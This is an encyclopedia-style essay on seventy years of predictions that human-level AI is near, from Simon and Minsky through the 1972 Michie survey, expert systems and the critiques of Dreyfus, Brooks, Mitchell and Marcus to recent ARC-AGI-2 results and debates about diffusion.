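# Predictions of imminent artificial intelligence: the criticisms, the role of science fiction, and the standing of long-range speculation

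## Seventy years of predictions that AI is near

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. The organisers proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Within five years, some of the participants said publicly that machines might overtake people in their own lifetimes. Researchers, executives and futurists have made similar predictions ever since, and every deadline that fell within the twentieth century passed without anyone building such a machine.

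The goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Definitions differ over which tasks count and which people set the standard, so two forecasters who both expect AGI by 2030 may expect different things. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of AI, describes talk of AGI as a revival of the dream of the field's founders and traces its popularity to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company DeepMind.

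An imminent-AI forecast is a prediction that such a machine will arrive within a few years, or about two decades at most. A forecast states what its author expects, ideally with a date and a probability. A scenario describes in detail one way the future could go. Its author need not think it the most probable, so a scenario that never happens is not necessarily a failed forecast. Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and win attention, money or influence for it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that accepts the inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, while diffusion is how far people have adopted it and how much it has changed work and the economy. A forecaster can be right about capability and still be wrong by decades about diffusion.

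### What the founders said

Many of the founders' predictions are now quoted as single sentences without context. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced some of them back to the original documents. He was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was trying to estimate when advanced AI might arrive, and he had encountered the argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because earlier ones were. That argument depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how often forecasts of a given kind come true. If early AI forecasts are the right class, their poor record is a reason to doubt new ones, but how poor that record is depends on what people actually predicted.

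The most famous predictions come from a speech that Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published text, credited jointly to Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. It contains four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

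The chess prediction was wrong, and it can be judged clearly because it has a resolution criterion, a stated observation that will show whether the forecast was right. The entry *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, an online catalogue set up in 2026, records that the strongest programs in 1968 played well below master level and that IBM's Deep Blue took the title only in 1997. The delay matters less than what people had thought chess would prove. Muehlhauser cites a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess play would understand the core of human intellect. Communications of the ACM points out that the winning techniques had little use outside chess.

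In the same speech, Simon made the broader claim that in a "visible future" machines would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to. He gave no date, but Muehlhauser thinks Simon meant the next few decades, judging by the ten-year predictions around the claim.

In a 1960 discussion of the division of labour in companies, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". His next sentence applied the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage. Without that context, the prediction reads as a forecast of mass unemployment as well as of AGI by 1980. To see how the doctrine works, suppose that a machine keeps accounts twenty times as fast as a person and clears rubble twice as fast. Moving an hour of machine time from accounts to rubble saves people two hours of digging but gives them twenty more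 hours of bookkeeping. As long as machine time is scarce, the owner keeps the machine on the accounts and hires people to clear the rubble, although the machine is better at both. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* attributes to Simon in 1965 the general conclusion that people and machines can both be fully employed, whatever their relative productivity.

Simon therefore expected people to keep a good deal of work in 1980. He named face-to-face services, some problem solving that has no set procedure, and jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had general human-level intelligence in mind at all, but the passage only partly supports this. People can keep a comparative advantage in some work even where machines do everything better, so Simon could have expected people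 to stay employed and still meant "any work" literally. However, he left people some of the problems that have no set procedure, and a machine with a person's general intelligence would have no obvious weakness at those. On either reading, the technical claim had failed by 1980.

Later retellings have dropped these qualifications and changed the dates. The entry *Herbert A. Simon* in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions takes the sentence from a 1965 book, which moves the deadline to 1985, and omits the passage on comparative advantage. According to Communications of the ACM, Simon predicted in 1960 that general-purpose superhuman intelligence would arrive within a decade. This version halves the time he gave and describes a more capable machine than he did.

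Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon's group agreed. Minsky died in 2016, but because he said "may", the prediction strictly cannot fail. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This prediction was firm, but it has no resolution criterion, since he did not say how long a generation lasts or what would count as a substantial solution. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) allows thirty years and marks the forecast as false in 1997, which is reasonable, though the thirty-year limit is the Archive's own.

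People noticed at the time that the predictions lacked dates. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Pierce had already told John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that McCarthy's optimism had not convinced him at all.

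Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, gave the same panel a technical reason for caution. A computer can imitate another machine only if someone can describe that machine completely, and nobody could describe the brain's circuitry or even how its parts worked. He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, had hedged even more in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military value before 1980. He reckoned this left about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published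 a full-length critique in 1965.

Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate the hype in the best-known quotations. He also guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking with optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them, but that with more than forty hours he would probably have come to share Shannon's view. He admits that he is guessing with knowledge of how the predictions turned out.

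Muehlhauser's study also shows that the historical record is skewed, because optimists had more reason to write their dates down. Most early AI papers contain no timeline. Of the 65 published forecasts he examined, only five came from the earliest AI scientists, including the mathematician I. J. Good. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the collection worked for an institute with ties to both groups, so the selection may reflect whom the institute knew.

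### The quotation in *Life*

By far the most extreme early forecast appeared in November 1970, in a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this timetable wishful and proposed fifteen years.

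Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found the denial in two histories of the field, one of which mentions a long written rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997, in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because it was changing computer systems during his visit. The article also has obvious errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when the real robot could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

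Minsky may still have made the remark. He had an interest in denying it, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky recalled in the interview that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest known record of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. However, the only evidence for the remark is an unreliable article, and the remark fits badly with the "generation" that Minsky had allowed in print three years earlier, so it should not count as his forecast. As of 2026, the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions nevertheless lists it under his name with a deadline of 1978, and the list does not mention that he disowned it.

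### The survey of 1972

A better guide to what the field expected is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to it. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported the results in the *Nature* paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question was how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. In the figures Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

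It was long unclear who had run the poll, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a research group that collects AI forecasts, leaves the question open. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, partly answered it from archives. Michie had written the questionnaire for a conference on the social implications of machine intelligence, held on Lake Como in June 1972, and afterwards distributed it to the larger group. He asked when adult-level machines would arrive, on a scale from five to fifty years, and how great the risk was of an ultimate "take-over" by machines. Among the 67, about half of those who answered the second question called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. McCarthy, who was at the conference, thought it "too early to speculate" about social consequences, although he and the others were willing to discuss dates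 and dangers.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the poll's median answer at fifty years, further off than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. This does not fit the common story that AI researchers have always said "twenty years". She also notes that the poll's 63 respondents outnumber the eleven other recorded predictions she counts from before 1980, and that public statements tend to be more optimistic than private opinion.

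The poll seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so someone who thought thirty-five years likely may have rounded up to fifty. Respondents apparently weren't asked how confident they were, so we can't test their calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The dates are easier to check. The 27% were wrong by 1992, the deadline for the 32% passed in 2022, and the remaining 42% have not been refuted.

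### Lost funding and the expert-system boom

Some funding had already been cut by the time of the poll. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that there was no prospect of one that could, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, after which funding for neural network research nearly disappeared. The Mansfield Amendment then required the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to favour work with a military mission over basic research, and DARPA's spending on AI fell around 1973. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill recommended moving money from building robots to biomedical and industrial applications. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of his report.

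Historians call this the first "AI winter", and many blame it on the founders' promises. The promises did harm, but Powell considers the label simplistic, and the chronology supports her view. The Mansfield Amendment changed what the government would pay for, and it covered more than AI. The historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes the years from about 1975 to 1985 as boom times, because the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up.

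The technical disappointment was still real. Early programs solved problems by searching through possible steps, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. A program that considers thirty options at each step faces 900 sequences after two steps and about 590 trillion after ten. This growth, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion, explains why methods that worked on small demonstrations failed on larger problems, and why success in the laboratory was a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

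The remedy was to give the program expert knowledge of one subject, so that it could discard most possibilities without examining them. Michie described an early case, DENDRAL, which identified organic compounds from laboratory measurements. One ether had 11,428,365 possible molecular structures. DENDRAL applied stored chemical rules to the compound's mass spectrum, which cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left one. The program outperformed chemists with doctorates on certain classes of compound. But its knowledge of chemistry was of no use for anything else.

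Programs of this type, called expert systems, became a business in the 1980s. R1, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, from which Muehlhauser takes these figures.

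Muehlhauser leans against counting this boom as a second round of failed AGI forecasts, though he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by asking whether researchers stood on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, then spent most of its length on how hard even narrow programs were to build. Muehlhauser's collection of published forecasts contains only three predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three relied on trend extrapolation, projecting the measured growth of computing power forward to the point where it would equal Moravec's and Waltz's estimates for the brain. Expert systems played little part in these forecasts.

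Textbooks also dropped the dream of a human-like machine after the early predictions had embarrassed the field, according to Communications of the ACM, and Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook opened with the aim of making computers more useful. Senior researchers were also warning their colleagues. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel of AI scientists, held near the height of the boom, whose moderator, Drew McDermott, feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster. The expert-system industry did shrink, and a long winter followed through the 1990s and early 2000s. The failed promise was a commercial one about narrow programs, so the episode is better evidence about hype in general than about forecasts of AGI.

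### The return of the general claim

The general claim returned with the neural networks of the 2010s, which repeatedly exceeded expectations after older programs had repeatedly fallen short. Computers beat the best players at the board game Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and wrote fluent text. Company heads began to give dates. According to Communications of the ACM, in 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected general-purpose superhuman intelligence within four or five years, and Elon Musk expected it within one or two.

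As of October 2026, published forecasts for AGI range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. Some critics say the near dates repeat reasoning errors the field has made since the 1950s, and others say the forecasts serve the people who make them. Defenders answer that measured progress now supports short timelines. A wider dispute is whether long-range speculation, which means reasoning about what may happen ten or more years ahead with little direct evidence, deserves serious effort at all.

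## The view that the forecasts repeat known errors of reasoning

Several of the sharpest critics of predictions that AGI is near have spent their careers building AI. Most of them accept that machines could in principle match human intelligence. They object to how forecasters reason from a laboratory result to a date, and they argue that forecasters have made the same few mistakes since the 1950s.

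### Early success and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked the field in 1965, had a brother, Stuart, who was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Hubert through Stuart to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led there.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) describes the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where striking success on simple tasks was followed by confident announcements and then very little progress. In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos could beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1960 Newell and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice. By 1965, Dreyfus wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on the full board. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems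 in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but none had done so by 1963.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, explained how such optimism arises. Researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems and assumed that the few left over would soon follow, but they had solved the simplest ones, and the remaining few were very hard. Projecting the early rate of success forward assumes that the remaining problems are no harder than the ones already solved, when researchers have usually solved the easy ones first.

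The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) notes that Dreyfus took the term from Bar-Hillel and credited his brother with a version of the joke in which a monkey climbs the tree. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found the same mistake in recent descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something far more general.

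Dreyfus also had a theory of why progress would stop. He cited a chess player's spoken commentary, published by Newell and Simon, in which the player begins by noticing that a rook is undefended and only then works through the possible moves. Newell and Simon estimated that a person examines fewer than a hundred positions before moving, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking the pieces one after another. He called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out.

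From this he predicted what computers would and would not do. They could handle rote association and small formal systems such as noughts and crosses, where context does not matter. They would make limited progress in chess and advanced mathematics, which have exact rules but too many possibilities to enumerate. No digital computer would manage activities that depend on unstated context, such as translating ordinary language, guessing riddles or recognising distorted patterns. Those would need a different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example. He concluded that "the boundary is near".

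Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). It separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have some limit in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs already did. Papert wrote that a limit has no bearing on research until someone can say where it is. He objected that Dreyfus had asserted stagnation without proposing any measure of progress, and had relied mostly on early experiments. While the paper was in press, a chess program beat Dreyfus. Papert also objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

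The question of capacity proved to be the important one. Deep Blue won at chess largely by counting out moves, on hardware vastly faster than anything available in 1965. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge in *AI prediction case study 2* that Dreyfus was right about the cycle of success and disappointment, and often for the right reasons, when most experts disagreed with him. They fault him for pushing his predictions to extremes, since digital computers went on to beat everyone at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages understandably.

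Dreyfus's map therefore failed on examples he had chosen. He deserves some credit, though, because the systems that learned to translate and to recognise distorted images were neural networks trained on data, without hand-written rules. He had approvingly quoted Shannon's wish for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Such systems now exist, but they run on the ordinary digital machines that he had ruled out.

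The first-step fallacy is still an error despite this failure, because a forecaster cannot infer from success on a narrow task how far away general intelligence is. This does not mean that general intelligence is far away, and Dreyfus was wrong to treat his doubts about one method as knowledge of a limit on AI.

### Names that assume the answer

McDermott (1976), himself an AI researcher, wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore of "crackpottery". According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the same title, he admitted to the faults he mocked.

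One fault was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic is a name that reminds the programmer what a piece of code is for. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott said the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

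Mitchell says that wishful mnemonics are one of four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. The others are the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, which Dreyfus attacks; the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines; and the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She thinks the field still uses wishful names. A person who has learned something can use it in a new setting, but "machine learning" systems so often fail at this that a subfield, transfer learning, is devoted to the problem. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The lead researcher on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, said that it had not "thought" it would win until towards the end of a game.

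The names of tests also affect how people interpret the results. Researchers call one test a reading comprehension dataset and another an evaluation of general language understanding. When programs scored above the people hired for comparison, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell replies that the tests cover only very limited versions of these abilities.

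Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, listed seven errors behind mistaken predictions. People overrate what a technology will do in the short run and underrate it in the long run. They imagine future AI as magic that has no limits. They see a system perform one task well and infer general competence. Everyday words that cover many abilities mislead them. They assume that exponential growth will continue. They picture a world in which only one thing has changed, as Hollywood does. And they expect new technology to spread much faster than it does.

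Brooks calls these misleading words "suitcase words", a term he took from Minsky, because each holds many meanings. Learning to use chopsticks has little in common with learning a tune, yet people say "learn" for both, and also for a machine that does something different again. "Play" is also misleading, because a good human player adapts to a small change in the rules of chess or Go, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not.

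Researchers can defend such words as shorthand whose meaning they understand, but Mitchell answers that shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think. However, renaming a program, as McDermott suggests, does not change what it does. If G0034 translates Russian well, it does so under any name. A bad name can therefore make people overestimate a system, but it is not evidence that the system lacks the ability it is named after.

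Parts of the criticism are also out of date. McDermott had in mind a programmer who labels a component by hand. Nobody labels the internal parts of a large neural network this way; engineers train it and then test what it can do, so the danger now lies mainly in how people name the tests. Brooks supported his point by observing that machine learning needed special code, special data and a custom design for every new subject. That was fair in 2017, but a single language model now translates, summarises and writes programs. Bender (2026) still objects that the term "AI" lumps together separate, purpose-built systems for protein folding, chess, translation and conversation. She is right about protein folding and championship chess, but one chatbot can both translate and converse.

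### From one performance to general competence

Brooks's most important objection concerns the habit of inferring broad competence from one good performance. The habit works well with people. A visitor who asks a stranger for directions and gets a confident, sensible reply will go on to ask how to pay on the bus, because someone who knows the way usually knows that too.

Brooks argued that people who heard about a program's caption for a photograph credited the program with all the knowledge a human would have when giving the same caption. If a person looks at a photograph and says that people are playing Frisbee in the park, anyone would assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 produced the same caption but could not answer any of those questions.

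Mitchell describes a mechanism that produces such gaps, called shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical associations in its training examples that lead to correct answers for the wrong reasons. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, for instance, a network can do well by responding to the grass. A person who got the same score would almost certainly know what a cow is, but this network's score will fall once it is shown cows on a beach.

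How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily but fail to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. He argued that the brain's sensory and motor systems are the product of a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a recent, thin layer on top, so people do not notice how hard the older skills are. Mitchell thinks experts still forget this. AlphaGo's makers called Go one of the most challenging of domains, and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades, which people find easy, would be much harder for a machine.

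Some of these examples are now out of date. Chatbots that accept pictures can answer Brooks's questions about the Frisbee. Brooks also wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By the summer of 2025, even Marcus, a persistent critic, accepted that language models could code at the level of an apprentice. Mitchell opened her 2021 paper with three technologies that had proved much harder than expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. Since then, conversational companions have become mass-market products and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but general housekeeping robots remain hard to build. Moravec's paradox fits this order fairly well, with conversation as the large exception. Mitchell had listed it among the things that people do without thinking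 and that are hardest for machines, yet machines could hold a conversation before they could reliably do housework.

The paradox also matters less to forecasts that define AGI by intellectual tasks alone, since they can leave out laundry and charades and do not depend on progress in robotics. A forecast of a machine that can do any work a person can do, such as Simon's in 1960, has to include those tasks.

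The ARC-AGI-2 test is one attempt to answer Mitchell's question of how anyone could assess real progress towards general AI. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has long argued that skill at a task shows little about a system's intelligence if the system has practised it extensively. He and his colleagues therefore built a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle in the evaluation sets, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the best AI score was 3.0%. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 92.5%.

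This result is serious evidence against one form of the criticism. Mitchell had written that deep-learning systems often could not learn the abstract concepts needed to transfer knowledge to new situations. A system that solves nine in ten of these puzzles is working out new rules from a handful of examples. It cannot simply have memorised the answers, because the organisers keep the scoring puzzles secret. Within fourteen months, it was clear that the 3.0% score had not been a sign of a lasting barrier.

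The score does not settle Brooks's separate objection. People who do well on such puzzles tend to reason well through unfamiliar problems at work, but researchers have to test a machine at work to find out whether the same is true of it. Developers can also practise on the public puzzles, which have the same format as the secret ones, so a high score may partly reflect skill with coloured grids. The test has "AGI" in its name, whereas McDermott would presumably have given it a neutral name, such as G0034, so that readers would ask what a score of 92.5% shows.

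If the critics dismiss every new score as mere performance, no observation could count against them. Dreyfus did better on this point than some of his successors because he named tasks that he said no digital computer would do, so people could discover that he was wrong. A fair test of Brooks's objection would use many very different tasks that the developers had not prepared for. If success on one task predicted success on the others about as well as it does in people, the inference from performance to competence would be sound for that system.

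### Marcus and the "sniff test"

Marcus has applied these criticisms to forecasts that put AGI two or three years away. He drafted an essay on such forecasts in the summer of 2025 and later published a long passage from it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he wrote that these timelines "don't even pass the sniff test".

He supports this with a list of failures. Language models made mistakes in telling the time, counting letters, comparing decimals and following the rules of chess, a game at which a 55-dollar Atari console from the 1970s could beat a billion-dollar model. They invented facts, and OpenAI's o3 did so more than its predecessors. They did poorly at planning, at reasoning about cause and effect, and in unfamiliar circumstances, a weakness he says he identified in his 1998 analysis of neural networks. They lacked stable models of the world and could not judge how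 likely their own beliefs were to be true. He argues that researchers had no principled solution to any of these problems and that expecting to solve them all within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief".

The argument is stronger if the problems are separate. Suppose there are eight, each with an 80% chance of being solved within three years. If they are independent, the chance of solving all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If they all result from one defect, a single advance might solve them together, and the chance is close to 80%. Marcus partly supports the idea of a common cause, since he blames the illegal chess moves on the lack of a stable model of the world. A common cause would make the problem deeper, but it would also make a sudden improvement across the list more plausible than he suggests.

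AGI also probably does not require a complete solution to every item. People misremember facts, misjudge their own certainty and lose to cheap chess programs. A system that does most intellectual work as well as people do could have all these faults to the same degree, and it could run a chess program when it needed one. Marcus rejects any lower standard. In his view the debate about AGI's risks becomes relevant only when machines can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and he saw no evidence of that outside menial work. He also requires that the solutions be in use, calling it laughable that all these problems will be "fully solved" and put into production within three years. He and the forecasters therefore disagree partly about what is being forecast.

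The period that Marcus considered too short runs until mid-2027 or mid-2028, so it is too early to say who was right. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are evidence against his complaint about unfamiliar circumstances, at least for puzzles. They provide little evidence about invented facts or reliability, where a system that is right nine times in ten may still be useless without supervision. Marcus is also closer to his opponents than his tone implies. He writes in a note at the end of his essay that even ten to twenty years would not be much time to prepare, and a forecast of AGI within twenty years would still count as imminent in the broad sense.

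### Exponential growth and magic

Many predictions of imminent AI are based on extrapolating trends, and Brooks thinks people trust exponential curves far too easily. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, used four data points to predict that the number of components on a microchip would double every year for the next ten years. The doubling continued for about fifty years, though each doubling eventually took more than two years. Brooks argues that this success led people in the technology industry to see exponentials everywhere.

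He gives three ways in which such a trend can fail. It can reach a physical limit, as chips do when so few electrons remain in a component that quantum effects take over. Customers can stop wanting more. Or the process may never have been exponential, and a few good years only made it look that way.

Brooks uses the iPod, Apple's music player, to show how exponential growth can stop when demand runs out. The storage on a 400-dollar iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The iPhone with the most storage that year had 256 gigabytes, because hardly anyone would pay for more once a device could hold their whole music collection.

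The example also shows how much an extrapolation depends on its data. When MIT Technology Review published a shorter version of the essay, it dated the same five iPods to 2002, 2003, 2004, 2006 and 2007. On those dates, storage doubled every fifteen months on average. This small correction lowers the projection for 2017 by about three-quarters, from 160,000 gigabytes to about 41,000, though the magazine kept the higher figure. Both projections are far too high, so Brooks's point stands.

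Brooks put AI in the third group. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took thirty years to develop, and he called its success an isolated event that no one had predicted. He thought more such events might come, but that no law determined how often. Since 2017, when he made this argument, researchers have measured steady growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and defenders of short timelines can cite this in reply. If the measurements are sound, it is hard to maintain that no regular process exists, and the remaining dispute is about how long the process will last.

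Moore's law is an awkward example for a sceptic. Someone who said in 1975 that no exponential lasts forever would have been right, but would have underestimated computers for the next forty years. A warning that growth must eventually stop is useful only if there is some reason to expect it to stop before the forecast date, such as a shortage of electricity, money or training data.

Forecasters who extrapolate also need a target, and many have followed Moravec in using the brain's estimated computing power. Mitchell calls this the fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain. In lecture slides, she quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest artificial networks only billions, and that he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Ten doublings would close a thousandfold gap, which would take twenty years if each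 doubling took two. Mitchell doubts that closing the gap would produce human understanding, because she favours the view that people think with concepts that grow out of having a body and living among others.

Mitchell's slides also quote Joseph Carlsmith, who thought it more likely than not that a thousand trillion operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". Someone who extrapolates carefully can therefore accept half of Mitchell's point. Sufficient hardware sets an earliest plausible date, and the software may come much later. The other half, that intelligence needs a body, remains unproven. Papert had already warned against assuming that a machine must reach a result in the way people do, and Mitchell (2022) leaves the matter open, listing how embodied intelligence needs to be among the questions that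 the fallacies raise.

Brooks has a related complaint about claims that contain no numbers. He imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not explain it and so would not know its limits. Newton might suppose that it would glow forever without recharging, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks says that people talk about AGI in the same way. When he doubts its powers, they tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be, and no evidence could refute that.

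This is a good objection to unlimited claims, but people who don't know a technology's limits can underestimate it as well as overestimate it. Brooks also asks whether Newton would guess that the phone could reach people anywhere in the world, and presumably Newton would not. Brooks partly concedes the point when he cites Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and remarks that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

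### From invention to use

The last error on Brooks's list is overestimating how fast things other than software change. He thinks people in the software industry make this error because their companies can update a website almost hourly, since each new copy costs next to nothing. The US Air Force flies bombers that it introduced in 1961 and expects to keep until at least 2040. Factories still run on a type of controller introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and technicians program it as though it were a set of relays. Tesla was advertising for technicians to work on these controllers on the day Brooks was writing. One large manufacturer of the equipment told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

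Brooks criticized a news story which claimed that robots would take half of all jobs within ten to twenty years. The story implied that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing that work in 2017 and that no one had given a realistic demonstration of one doing it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this into a general account. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy, each with its own pace. By "normal" they mean that people will absorb AI over decades, as they did electricity and the internet, and that institutions will keep control of the process. They count those earlier technologies as normal too, so the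 word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs around electric power, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

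They also connect slow diffusion with the gap between performance and competence. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests subject knowledge, which language models have in abundance, and gives little weight to the practical skills lawyers need, which are harder to measure. A forecaster who infers from the exam score that lawyers will be replaced makes two of the errors Brooks describes, one about competence and one about deployment.

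The evidence from past technologies is strong, but it applies better to some forecasts than to others. Brooks's examples are nearly all heavy equipment, which owners keep for decades because it costs so much to replace, whereas people can use a chatbot on the phones and computers they already own. Slow adoption also cannot refute a forecast that is only about what AI will be able to do.

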